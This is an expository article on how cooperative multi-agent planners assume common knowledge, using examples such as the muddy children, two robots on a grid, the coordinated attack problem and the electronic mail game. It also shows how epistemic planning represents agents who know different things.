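# Common Knowledge Assumptions in Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning

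## What a cooperative planner takes to be common knowledge

In artificial intelligence, cooperative multi-agent planning studies how a team of agents, such as warehouse robots or a robot and its human partner, can find a course of action that achieves a shared goal. Agents who cannot talk beforehand can still do this if each can predict the others well enough. Most planning methods make this prediction possible by assuming that every agent knows the starting state, the team's goal, what each action does and how the others choose among plans. They also assume that every agent knows that the others know all this, knows that they know that it knows, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists call this common knowledge.

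### From one planner to several

The simplest planning problem has one agent. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) uses the example of a father collecting and wrapping a present for his daughter. A planning task consists of an initial state (the father is at home, the present is at the post office and unwrapped), a set of actions (go to the post office, pick up the present, go home, wrap it) and a goal (the present is at home and wrapped). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds.

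A function $\gamma$ gives the state $\gamma(s,a)$ that results from doing action $a$ in state $s$. It is undefined where the action is impossible, for example when the father tries to wrap a present he does not hold. A sequence $a_1, \dots, a_n$ solves the task if doing the actions in order from the initial state $s_0$ ends in a goal state. The father's solution is to go to the present, pick it up, return and wrap it. He has to know where the present is, or at least how to find out, but he doesn't have to consider whether anybody else knows.

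To plan for several agents, Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, add an owner function to the task, which assigns every action to the one agent who can carry it out. The goal becomes a joint goal, which all the agents want to bring about together. A central computer could still solve such a task and send each agent its share of the plan, in which case only the computer needs a model of the whole problem.

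Common knowledge matters in the harder arrangement, which has no central computer. Each agent computes a plan for the whole team, then carries out its own part. *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that work this way. The robots agree on nothing beforehand and coordinate implicitly, by watching one another's moves during execution. When a robot sees a move it expected, it strikes that move off its plan. When it sees a different one, it plans again from the new situation. Nothing forces the robots' plans to match, so the team's success depends on what each robot can assume about the others.

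### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

Suppose every student in a class has heard, each from a different source, that the instructor will be late. The fact is then shared knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, but each student may believe that she alone has heard. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), which calls shared knowledge "mutual knowledge".

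Shared knowledge comes in levels. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows $\varphi$". Then $E^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$, $E^3\varphi$ adds another "everyone knows that", and so on. Common knowledge is the whole infinite list at once:

$$C\varphi \;=\; E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Burigana and Fabiano (2026) use this definition in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, the official guideline for the 2026 International Planning Competition's epistemic track, a contest for planners that reason about what agents know. Nobody can know something false, so each level implies the one below it, but no level implies the one above.

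Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*. The economist Robert Aumann gave his own definition in 1976. Lewis wanted to explain how people keep to a convention, which is close to the planner's problem of coordinating without an agreement. He later regretted the name "common knowledge", because what a group holds in common this way need not be knowledge, or even true. The same concern applies to planners, so "common belief" is the better term where agents can be mistaken.

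### The possible-worlds picture

A program cannot check infinitely many statements about who knows what one by one, so the standard approach is to use an epistemic model. The model consists of a set of possible worlds, a label on each world listing the facts true there, and a relation for each agent linking the worlds that agent cannot tell apart. An epistemic state is an epistemic model with one world marked as the actual one. An agent knows a fact at a world if the fact is true in that world and in every other world the agent cannot tell apart from it.

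Everyone knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ holds in every world one step from the actual one along any agent's link. Everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ holds in every world two steps away, even if the steps use different agents' links. So $\varphi$ is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every world reachable from the actual one through a chain of links of any length, using any mix of agents' links. In a finite model, a program can check this with an ordinary graph search.

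The two notions differ in a small model of two children who may have mud on their foreheads. This version follows *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022). Each child sees the other's forehead but not her own. There are four worlds, written as pairs with child 1 first, where 1 means muddy and 0 means clean: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Child 1 cannot tell (1,1) from (0,1), or (1,0) from (0,0), because in each case the two worlds differ only in her own forehead. For the same reason, child 2 cannot tell (1,1) from (1,0), or (0,1) from (0,0).

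Suppose both children are muddy. Child 1 considers (1,1) and (0,1) possible, and child 2 considers (1,1) and (1,0) possible. At least one child is muddy in all of these states, so both children know that at least one of them is muddy. But child 1 does not know that child 2 knows this. Child 1 thinks she may be clean, in which case the state is (0,1). In that state, child 2 would see a clean forehead and consider (0,0) possible, where nobody is muddy. Because this chain from (1,1) to (0,0) has two links, the children's shared knowledge fails at the second level.

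Common knowledge can let agents draw conclusions that they could not draw if each merely knew the same fact. When the children's father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, both already know it, but his remark eliminates the world (0,0), where neither is muddy. Each child then says that she does not know whether she is muddy. This rules out (0,1) and (1,0), because the only muddy child in either of those worlds would have known at once. Both children now know that they are muddy, which they could not have worked out without their father's remark.

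A larger group can have many more levels of shared knowledge than the two children and still lack common knowledge. In a variant from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, $k$ people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each step along a chain can change one face, so the world in which everybody is clean is exactly $k$ steps away. "Somebody has sauce on their face" is therefore shared knowledge up to level $k-1$, but not at level $k$. With ten messy diners, it is shared knowledge nine levels deep but still not common knowledge.

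### Four assumptions and two robots

Nebel and colleagues illustrate their problem with two robots on a map of four cells. Cells v1, v2 and v3 lie in a row, and v4 hangs off the middle one, so that every route passes through v2. A round robot, C, stands on v3 and has to get to v2. A square robot, S, stands on v1 and has to get to v3. The robots move one at a time, one cell per move, and only into an empty cell. They are in each other's way, and v4 is the only place to step aside. The shortest plan takes five moves:

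1. C moves from v3 to v2.
2. C moves from v2 to v4.
3. S moves from v1 to v2.
4. S moves from v2 to v3.
5. C moves from v4 to v2.

S can step aside instead. It moves through v2 to v4, C passes through v2 to v1, S goes back through v2 to v3, and C returns to v2, for a total of seven moves. This plan and the five-move plan are the only two that never repeat an arrangement of the robots, because the legal moves join the twelve possible arrangements into a single ring. The start and the goal are five steps apart in one direction around the ring and seven in the other.

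Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018) use the same robots in *Better Eager Than Lazy?* and explain that both can find the five-move plan separately when they can observe everything, they know the goals, and actions have predictable results. These conditions, together with the way the robots choose between plans, give the four things that a cooperative planner usually takes to be common knowledge: the initial state, the goal, what actions do, and planning behaviour, the rule by which an agent picks one plan among those that would reach the goal.

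The initial state here is the map and the robots' positions. To rely on the short plan, S must know this state and also know that C knows it. Suppose both robots know about cell v4, but S is not sure that C does. A robot that doesn't know about v4 sees three cells in a row and two robots that cannot get past each other, so it has no plan. S therefore can't count on C to make the first two moves of the short plan, and has a reason to go first itself and take the seven-move route, even though both robots know the whole map.

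The joint goal matters right after the first move, when C is on v2, its own destination. If C cared only about its own arrival, it would stay there and S would remain on v1 forever. C moves on to v4 because the joint goal is reached only when both robots are at their destinations. C also has to know S's destination, because if it were v1, where S already stands, the task would be finished after one move. It makes sense for S to wait on v1 only because S knows that C wants to let it through. Bolander and colleagues show that the same two robots need seven moves when destinations are private.

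The common knowledge about actions includes both their effects and who sees them. In this example, a move always succeeds, shifts one robot by one cell, and is seen by the other robot. If the robots' positions are common knowledge before a move, they are therefore still common knowledge after it. C relies on this when it stops on v4, because it knows that S has seen it leave v2 and can expect S to come forward. If C could leave v2 unseen, it might wait on v4 while S didn't know that the way was clear.

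Even with all of this in place, the robots can still fail, because there are two plans and nothing so far specifies which to use. Each robot may choose either one, which gives four cases.

| C's plan | S's plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Five moves, C first | Five moves, C first | C goes first and the robots finish in five moves |
| Seven moves, S first | Seven moves, S first | S goes first and the robots finish in seven moves |
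| Five moves, C first | Seven moves, S first | Both want to start; one does, and the other can replan and follow |
| Seven moves, S first | Five moves, C first | Each waits for the other, forever |

The last row is a deadlock, in which the agents have not reached the goal and each waits for another to act. Both robots know the map, the goal and the moves, and each has a correct plan. If it is common knowledge that both robots choose the shortest plan, the deadlock disappears, because the only shortest plan has five moves and starts with a move by C. On a map with several shortest plans, this rule would not determine which one to choose.

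Unlike the other three assumptions, planning behaviour does not always have to be known by the team. The robots of Nebel and colleagues do not reason about one another's rules. Each plans, watches and replans when something unexpected happens. The success guarantee requires all the robots to follow a suitable rule, which is to choose a shortest plan and, among the shortest, prefer one in which the robot itself moves first. The designer has to ensure this, more than the robots have to know it. Each robot uses the other three assumptions directly to calculate what the team will do.

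### Knowing the state and knowing the possibilities

In the two-robot example there is a single possible world, and everything true in it is common knowledge. In the muddy children example there are four, and neither child knows that the actual world is (1,1). It is common knowledge that the actual world is one of the four, so these worlds are the children's commonly known possibilities. Who can see what is also common knowledge. "Each child knows whether the other is muddy" holds in all four worlds, so it is common knowledge even though the state of the foreheads is not.

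The children's reasoning uses this weaker kind of common knowledge at every step. When child 1 asks what child 2 would think if child 1 were clean, she follows child 2's link out of the world (0,1), which requires knowing where child 2's links go. Child 2 must know the same about child 1, and each must know that the other knows it. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* explicitly states this assumption for this model. *Knowing the Model* (2016) argues more generally that epistemic logic has tacitly taken the model to be common knowledge, and that Kripke models, the standard possible-worlds models, are just those that the agents commonly know. It also sketches a broader class of models for agents who know the model only partly or unequally.

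Burigana and Fabiano's guideline has an example closer to planning. Four blocks stand in three columns. Three agents watch through cameras, one from directly above, one from the upper left and one from the upper right. All three see the top blocks, b2, b3 and b4. They know that a fourth block, b1, must be under one of the others, which gives three possible worlds. Only the left-hand agent can see that b1 is under b2. It is common knowledge that nothing lies on top of b2, b3 or b4, because this holds in all three worlds, but the position of b1 is not common knowledge. The agents also know where each camera is, so the left-hand agent can work out that the other two don't know where b1 is.

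When the true state is common knowledge and actions are predictable, a fixed sequence such as the five moves above is enough. If only the set of possible states is common knowledge, the agents generally need a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, so that they can act on what they learn along the way. They must also consider each step from the perspective of the agent who has to take it.

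Planners that do not assume common knowledge of the state or the goal therefore tend to assume common knowledge of the possibilities instead. In the work of Nebel and colleagues, only the robot itself knows its destination, but the list of its possible destinations is common knowledge and must include the true one. Their proofs do not cover a robot whose destination is not on its list.

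## How common knowledge is established, and when it cannot be

A team can plan around a commonly known map, goal or list of destinations only if something has made it common knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two ways this can happen, both taken from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. One is membership in a community, which is how licensed drivers commonly know what a red light means. The other is being present together at an event, as the muddy children are when their father speaks to them as a group.

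### Public events

The father's remark helps the children because he makes it to the group, so each child hears it and also knows that the others hear it. If he told each child the same thing privately, without the others noticing, it would help none of them.

Halpern and Moses express this as a rule. Let $P$ stand for "the father has announced that somebody is muddy" and $\varphi$ for "somebody is muddy". Suppose that, in every possible course of events, everyone knows both $P$ and $\varphi$ whenever $P$ is true. Then $\varphi$ is common knowledge whenever $P$ is true:

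$$\text{from } P \rightarrow E(P \wedge \varphi) \text{ infer } P \rightarrow C\varphi$$

Each level follows from the one before, so the children do not have to learn them one at a time. Once the father has spoken, everyone knows that he has. Everyone also knows that he cannot speak without everyone knowing it, so everyone knows that everyone knows. The same reasoning applies to this conclusion and can be repeated indefinitely.

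The rule applies only if it is already common knowledge that every child hears and understands whatever the father says aloud. If child 1 suspected that child 2 wasn't listening, she would not know from the remark that child 2 knew at least one child was muddy, so she could not work out that she was muddy herself.

David Lewis described a similar mechanism using reasons to believe. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) restates his three conditions under which a "witness", such as the father's announcement, generates common knowledge of a fact. Everyone has reason to believe that the witness holds, the witness indicates the fact to everyone, and it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe the witness holds. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) uses a later version that makes explicit a further requirement that the agents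 share standards of reasoning. Without this, child 1 might know that child 2 heard the remark and still not know what she concluded from it.

A robot's move in full view of its teammates is a public event in the same way. A shared memory has a stronger effect, because if all the agents in a group know exactly what it contains and nothing else, anything one of them knows is common knowledge among them.

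### The coordinated attack problem

Robots in different buildings cannot watch one another, so they have to send messages. In 1978, the computer scientist Jim Gray described the difficulty with this in what became known as the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no initial plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals can never attack.

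Suppose General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A waits for an acknowledgement. B sends one and A receives it, but B doesn't know that it arrived. B knows that A will not attack without the acknowledgement, so B now needs an acknowledgement in turn. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but whoever sent the last message is always unsure whether it arrived.

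An induction on the number of delivered messages shows that no other scheme would help. If no messages arrive, B has heard nothing about an attack, so the generals cannot attack together. Suppose no scheme works with $k$ delivered messages, but some scheme works with $k+1$. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had not. Because the scheme never lets one general attack alone, the other general would attack without that message too. They would then attack together after only $k$ messages, which contradicts the assumption.

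Halpern and Moses prove that if a scheme guarantees the generals attack together or not at all, the attack is common knowledge whenever it takes place. Each attacking general can infer from the guarantee that the other is attacking too. A joint attack therefore cannot happen without both generals knowing of it, so it is common knowledge by the rule for public events.

The other theorem covers any system in which messages may fail to arrive and an agent who hears nothing cannot rule out that all of its own messages failed. In such a system, anything that is common knowledge after messages arrive would also have been common knowledge at that time if none had arrived. The generals therefore cannot gain common knowledge of an agreement to attack, since they would have no agreement without messages. They can still have common knowledge of the time on a clock that everyone can see, because at five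 o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not any messages arrive. The theorem also holds if every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

Even when the generals need not attack simultaneously, no scheme over an unreliable channel can guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow. Halpern and Moses note that a scheme can make it highly probable that the other will attack, given suitable odds of message delivery.

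### Common knowledge as a planning goal

Bolander (2019), in *Epistemic Planning*, writes the generals' problem as a planning task. Let $d$ be the fact that general a will attack at dawn. The initial state has two possible worlds, one where $d$ is true and one where it is false, and only general b cannot tell them apart. The generals can send the messenger from a to b or from b to a. Each action has two possible outcomes, arrival and loss, which the sender cannot tell apart.

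After $n$ successful deliveries, the epistemic state is a chain of $n+2$ worlds whose links alternate between a and b. The actual world is at one end, and $d$ is false only at the other end, $n+1$ steps away, so $E^n d$ holds but $E^{n+1}d$ does not. A planner can therefore achieve $E^n d$ with $n$ messages for any finite $n$. No plan achieves $Cd$, because each message lengthens the chain without removing the world at the far end.

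A planner that only tried longer and longer sequences of messages would never discover this. When the conditions and effects of actions don't refer to anyone's knowledge, as in this case, an algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. Once an action's conditions can refer to what agents know, no algorithm can do this for every task.

### When every message arrives

Even a channel that never loses a message may fail to produce common knowledge. In an example from Halpern and Moses, one robot, R2, sends another, D2, an undated message at time $t_S$. It is common knowledge that the message arrives either at once or exactly $\epsilon$ seconds later. R2 cannot be sure that D2 has the message until $t_S+\epsilon$. The message might have arrived instantly, so D2 has to wait $\epsilon$ seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. Since D2 may have received it as late as $t_S+\epsilon$,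 R2 cannot be sure that D2 has finished waiting until $t_S+2\epsilon$. Every further "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another $\epsilon$ seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many of these levels, so the robots never reach it.

The robots can't gain common knowledge because the delay is uncertain, however short it is. If the message always took exactly $\epsilon$ seconds, its content would be common knowledge at $t_S+\epsilon$. The same is true if the delay varies but R2 writes the sending time on the message and both robots read the same clock. In both cases the robots can gain common knowledge at the same instant. They have to gain it together because a fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows that it is.

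Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical computer systems can never gain common knowledge they didn't have at the start, because clocks and networks are never perfectly exact. The same is true of people. The muddy children, for example, cannot be sure they all took in their father's words at the same instant. But most teamwork does not require perfect simultaneity, and Halpern and Moses define weaker states of knowledge that real systems can attain.

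| State of knowledge | When the agents learn the fact | What can produce it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | All at the same instant | A message with an exactly known delay, or a dated one with a maximum delay and a shared clock | Simultaneous action |
| $\epsilon$-common knowledge | All within $\epsilon$ seconds of one another | A broadcast that reaches everyone within such a window | Actions at most $\epsilon$ seconds apart |
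| Timestamped common knowledge | Each by time $T$ on its own clock | Dated messages, with limits on the delay and on how far clocks differ | Actions at the same clock reading or in the same phase |
| Eventual common knowledge | Each at some time | A broadcast that always arrives, however late | Actions that everyone takes sooner or later |

Common knowledge of $\varphi$ is the weakest state $X$ that satisfies $X \equiv E(\varphi \wedge X)$, meaning that everyone knows $\varphi$ and knows that the group is in state $X$. Each weaker form of common knowledge has the same structure. For $\epsilon$-common knowledge, "everyone knows" becomes "everyone comes to know within a window of $\epsilon$ seconds". A channel with no limit on its delays can produce eventual common knowledge, but not $\epsilon$-common knowledge for any $\epsilon$.

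A team may also act as though it had full common knowledge if no agent will ever observe anything that contradicts that assumption. Halpern and Moses give the example of a protocol that runs in phases, in which no message arrives in the wrong phase. A planner can then treat the agents as entering each phase simultaneously, even though they do not. This is a good justification for planning models in which robots move in turns, provided each robot waits until it has seen the previous move.

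*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) redefines common knowledge in terms of what the sender knows when she sends a message and what the receiver knows when he receives it, even if these are different times. Common knowledge in this sense can arise if, in every possible course of events, the message is either both sent and received or neither. For example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but may take between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. The first can start preparing when she sends the emissary and the second when the emissary arrives, and both will be ready in time. On the traditional definition, the good conditions would not be common knowledge before sundown. The new definition allows for uncertain timing,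 but it still requires that the emissary be certain to arrive.

### The electronic mail game

The generals require certainty, but *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that agents who accept a small risk can also fail to reach a good outcome, even with many levels of shared knowledge.

*Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) uses a variant of the game with simple numbers. Two players, Row and Column, each choose A or B, and a fair coin determines whether the game is $G_A$ or $G_B$. A always yields a payoff of 0. B yields 1 if the game is $G_B$ and the other player also chooses B, and −2 otherwise. B is therefore worth choosing only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of yielding 1.

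Only Row learns how the coin landed. If the game is $G_B$, Row's computer sends a message to Column's, and the two computers then automatically acknowledge each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of getting lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent. A player whose computer sent at least one message knows that either the last one or the reply to it got lost.

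| Player and messages sent | What the player considers possible | Most that B can pay on average |
|---|---|---|
| Row, 0 | The game is $G_A$ | $-2$ |
| Column, 0 | $G_A$ (10/11), or $G_B$ with Row's first message lost (1/11) | $-19/11$ |
| Row, 1 | First message lost (10/19), or Column's reply lost (9/19) | $-11/19$ |
| Column, 1 | Reply lost (10/19), or Row's second message lost (9/19) | $-11/19$ |

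Each line of the table depends on the one above it. Row chooses A if he has sent nothing, because A is always better in $G_A$. If Column has sent nothing, she thinks Row has probably sent nothing either, so she chooses A too. Row knows this, and if he has sent one message, there is a 10/19 chance that it got lost and that Column will choose A. Even if she were sure to choose B when the message arrived, Row could expect only $-2 \cdot \tfrac{10}{19} + 1 \cdot \tfrac{9}{19} = -\tfrac{11}{19}$ from choosing B. The same calculation applies to every larger number of messages, so both players always choose A.

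A more reliable channel would not help. A reply can get lost only if the original message arrived, so a player who gets no reply always thinks it more likely that their own last message was lost than that the reply was. After a long exchange, both players know that the game is $G_B$, and know that they know it to many levels, but they still choose A. If it were common knowledge that the game was $G_B$, both choosing B would be an equilibrium. *Faulty Communication*, a later study of variations on the game, finds that the players also fail to coordinate on B with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

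### Common p-belief

The result depends on the endless acknowledgements. Suppose that Row's computer sends one message when the game is $G_B$ and Column's never replies. If Column receives the message, she knows that the game is $G_B$. Row believes with probability 9/10 that it arrived. If Column chooses B whenever she receives the message, Row can expect $\tfrac{9}{10} \cdot 1 - \tfrac{1}{10} \cdot 2 = 0.7$ from choosing B. Column then gets 1 from choosing B when the message arrives, and she does better with A when it doesn't. The players therefore both choose B in nine out of ten cases of $G_B$, with only one level of shared knowledge.

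*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) developed the concept of common $p$-belief, which explains the difference. An agent $p$-believes a fact if she gives it a probability of at least $p$. An event is $p$-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone $p$-believes that it has happened. A fact is common $p$-belief if a $p$-evident event has happened and everyone $p$-believes the fact whenever that event happens. This is the rule for public events with "$p$-believes" in place of "knows".

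In the version with one message, its arrival is a 9/10-evident event, so it is common 9/10-belief that the game is $G_B$, which exceeds the two thirds that B requires. In the version with endless replies, an event that rules out $G_A$, such as "the computers sent at least twenty messages", is never $p$-evident for any $p$ above 9/19. In the shortest exchange for which the event is true, one player cannot tell this exchange from one that is a message shorter, and gives the shorter one a probability of at least 10/19. Therefore, however many messages the computers send, it never becomes common $p$-belief that the game is $G_B$ for any $p$ above 9/19.

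For a team that can tolerate occasional failure, high common $p$-belief is thus a better target than many levels of shared knowledge, and additional acknowledgements don't necessarily help. Morris (1999) shows that replacing "knowledge" with "belief with probability $p$" gives very different results depending on the starting definition of common knowledge. In particular, holding each level of belief separately with probability $p$ does not amount to common $p$-belief. The method also still assumes some ordinary common knowledge, because both players' calculations rely on the payoffs, the fair coin and the failure rate.

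### Can people coordinate without common knowledge?

Lederman thinks that the theory is at fault in both puzzles. If two generals exchanged seventeen messages and still did not attack, their queen would reasonably want to know why. In experiments on close relatives of the electronic mail game, people often choose B after only a few messages. Lederman argues that choosing B is sensible and that the mistake lies in the theory's background assumptions, most notably that the players commonly know that they are both rational. Without this assumption, the argument that they must choose A fails.

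He shows this by adding an irrational type of Row, who chooses B after sending a single message even though it is a bad bet. Suppose Column has sent one message and thinks there is a 60% chance that Row is of this type. Her expected payoff from B is then $7/19$, so B is the rational choice for her. Other rational players who take such possibilities seriously can also choose B after more messages. This can happen even when the players believe in each other's rationality to any given finite number of levels. Likewise, the generals can rationally attack without common belief that they will.

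Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that people may never have common knowledge. Roman and Columba, two perfect reasoners on a game show, look at a toy sailboat with a 300 cm mast. Each wins $1,000 if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, but a player who presses alone pays $100. Obviously they should both press. But neither knows exactly how tall the mast looks to the other, and they have publicly learned how much such impressions vary. If it looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 3% shorter, or 291 cm, to Columba. If it did look 291 cm tall to her, then for all she would know, it would look about 282 cm to Roman. After 37 such steps the height is $0.97^{37} \times 300 \approx 97$ cm, so it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

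Lederman attributes their success to experience. People generally do their part when it is plain what would be best for everyone, as when pedestrians avoid walking into each other. Roman therefore doesn't need to consider what Columba thinks he thinks to predict that she will press her button.

Bozdag and Roy accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge in the standard sense, but argue that they have it in Lewis's sense. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is only 291 cm tall, but this doesn't give him a reason to believe that it is. The chain of 37 steps links things that the players cannot rule out, so it doesn't remove their reasons to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm and that the other player has such reasons. Bozdag and Roy assume that the players' clear view of each other and the boat is a suitable witness. Their conclusion is also weaker than what the generals wanted,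 since a good reason to believe something is not a guarantee. Thomason, who defends the use of common knowledge and similar attitudes, treats objections of this kind as a form of scepticism, which calls for a philosophical answer rather than a technical one.

One could also reply that near-certainty is enough and that Roman and Columba have common $p$-belief. Lederman answers that this reply concedes too much, because the case for common $p$-belief depends on people being able to have common certainty about something. The calculations for the electronic mail game do depend on common certainty, since the players are certain of the rules.

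The disagreement matters less for planning than it might seem. Newly built robots have no shared history to learn from, but their designer can give them all the same rule for a situation, as with the robots of Nebel and colleagues. The rule takes the place of the experience in Lederman's account. The sailboat example is more of a problem for robots that estimate distances with noisy sensors. A planner that represents positions as cells on a grid avoids this problem only by assuming that every robot always identifies the right cell.

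### When a planner can assume common knowledge

The safest basis for common knowledge is a common source. Halpern and Moses point out that anything true in every possible run of a system is common knowledge among its members, including information that the designer gives them before they start. If every robot always starts with the same map, goals and action descriptions, a planner can treat these as common knowledge. But if a robot thinks that one of its teammates may still have last week's map, this week's map is not common knowledge, even if they all have it.

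Facts that emerge later, such as a blocked corridor or a new destination, can become common knowledge only through a channel that always reaches everyone. The agents must also commonly know that it does, and its delays must be limited unless timing doesn't matter to the task. The same conditions apply when agents with private goals announce that they have succeeded. If messages can get lost, a planner should work out how much knowledge the task requires.

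Suppose cell v4 has just opened in the two-robot example, and a dispatcher radios the news to both robots. They know everything else about the task, and both look for shortest plans. S can wait for C to go first only if S knows that C has heard the news. C would go first whether or not S had heard, because S would have no plan without v4. One acknowledgement from C to S is therefore enough, but no number of acknowledgements would be enough if the robots had to move at exactly the same moment. When even one acknowledgement is hard to guarantee, some teams aim instead for mutual belief about their goals.

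Agents that can see each other may not need messages to establish common knowledge, but each must see the event and be able to know that the others see it. A robot that watches a teammate through a one-way window learns where the teammate is, but the teammate doesn't know that the robot knows this, so the position is not common knowledge. The same is true if the window is ordinary glass but the teammate thinks it might be one-way.

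## Planning when agents know different things about the initial state

Agents on a team rarely start out knowing the same facts. Epistemic planning handles this by making each agent's knowledge part of the state. A planner can then check what each agent will know at each step and include steps in which one agent informs another.

Engesser and colleagues explain their version with an example about two friends. Bob wants to borrow Anne's apartment while she is on vacation, and Anne is happy to lend it, so their joint goal is for Bob to be able to get in when he arrives. Anne thinks of a plan in which she puts the key under the door mat, and Bob takes it and opens the door. Every step is possible, but Bob won't know where to look. The plan works if Anne also calls him to say where the key is. She doesn't have to tell him anything else, because he can work out the rest.

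### Each agent's view of the state

Suppose Anne has already hidden the key, and let $m$ stand for "the key is under the mat". The epistemic state $s$ has two worlds. In $w$, the actual world, $m$ is true, and in $v$ it is false. Anne can tell the two worlds apart, but Bob can't. So Anne knows $m$, Bob does not, and Anne knows that he does not.

This is how the situation looks to an observer who knows everything, because it marks $w$ as the actual world. Bob could not mark $w$, because he cannot tell it apart from $v$. To represent what a single agent knows, Engesser and colleagues let a state have several marked worlds, called designated worlds. A statement holds in such a state if it holds in every designated world. Agent $i$'s local view, written $s^i$, designates every world that $i$ cannot tell apart from a designated world of $s$. Anne's view is the same as $s$, while Bob's view designates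 both $w$ and $v$. So $m$ holds in Anne's view but not in Bob's, which matches what each of them knows.

A perspective shift applies this operation to another agent's view. Anne's picture of Bob's view is $(s^{Anne})^{Bob}$, which here is the same as Bob's view because Anne knows the actual state. An agent who doesn't know the actual state may have to allow for more possibilities. In Burigana and Fabiano's example of the blocks and cameras, the left-hand agent knows where b1 is, so its own view has one designated world. The right-hand agent can only tell that b1 is under b2 or b3. If b1 were under b3, the left-hand agent could not distinguish this from b1 being under b4. So from the right-hand agent's perspective, the left-hand agent might consider any of the three worlds possible.

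### What happens when Bob tries to take the key

Agents can also be unsure about what an action did. Dynamic epistemic logic, the formalism that Engesser and colleagues use, represents an action with an event model. The model lists the events that might occur, each with a precondition (what must be true for it to happen) and a postcondition (what it changes). As with worlds, each agent's links connect the events it cannot tell apart.

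Let $h$ stand for "Bob has the key". The action in which Bob tries to take the key from under the mat has two events. Event $e$ has the precondition $m$, and makes $h$ true and $m$ false. Event $f$ has the precondition "not $m$" and changes nothing. Bob can tell the events apart because he either gets the key or doesn't. Anne knows that he is trying, but she can't tell them apart because she is away.

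The product update computes the state that results from an action. It pairs every world with every event whose precondition holds there.

| World | Event | Does the precondition hold? | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ (key under the mat) | $e$ (Bob finds it) | Yes | $(w,e)$: Bob has the key |
| $w$ (key under the mat) | $f$ (Bob finds nothing) | No | None |
| $v$ (no key under the mat) | $e$ (Bob finds it) | No | None |
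| $v$ (no key under the mat) | $f$ (Bob finds nothing) | Yes | $(v,f)$: Bob has no key |

An agent cannot tell two of the new worlds apart if it could tell apart neither the old worlds nor the events:

$$(w,e) \sim_i (v,f) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad w \sim_i v \ \text{ and } \ e \sim_i f$$

Bob could not tell $w$ from $v$, but he can tell $e$ from $f$, so he has no link between the two new worlds. Anne cannot tell $e$ from $f$, but she could already tell $w$ from $v$, so she has no link between them either.

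A new world is designated if its old world and its event were both designated. Starting from $s$, only $(w,e)$ is designated, so Bob has the key. This is common knowledge even though Anne saw nothing, because she knew that the key was there and that Bob was trying to take it. Starting from Bob's view, both $(w,e)$ and $(v,f)$ are designated, and in $(v,f)$ he has no key. He knows that he will find out what is under the mat, but not that it will be the key.

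An ordinary planner that starts from $s$ would therefore accept "Bob takes the key" as a complete plan, and so would one that starts from Anne's view, which is the same as $s$. But Bob has to carry out the plan, and from his perspective it might fail. Engesser and colleagues assume that agents act only on plans that are guaranteed to reach the goal, so Anne cannot count on Bob to look under the mat. In practice, Bob might look anyway, since it takes almost no effort, but predicting this would require a model that weighs probabilities and effort, as planners that use probabilistic beliefs do.

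Anne's call is an event model with a single event, which has precondition $m$ and changes no physical facts. Its product update removes $v$, because $m$ is false there. Bob's view now contains only the world in which the key is under the mat, so he knows that taking the key will work. Modelling the call as one event that both agents observe assumes that it always gets through and that both know it has.

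### Implicitly coordinated plans

Engesser and colleagues turn this reasoning into a definition. Write $((a))\varphi$ for "action $a$ is possible and $\varphi$ will hold after it, whatever its outcome". Let $\gamma$ be the joint goal and let $i_k$ be the owner of the $k$-th action in a sequence of $n$ actions. The condition is built up backwards from the goal:

$$\Phi_n = \gamma, \qquad \Phi_{k-1} = K_{i_k}((a_k))\,\Phi_k$$

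The sequence is an implicitly coordinated plan if $\Phi_0$ holds in the initial state.

In an implicitly coordinated plan, the owner of the first action must know that the action is possible and that the remaining steps will then form an implicitly coordinated plan. The owner of the second action will therefore know the same about that action and the steps after it, and so on to the goal. The plan with the call satisfies $K_{Anne}((\text{call}))\,K_{Bob}((\text{take}))\,h$. Without the call, the plan would need $K_{Bob}((\text{take}))\,h$, which is false.

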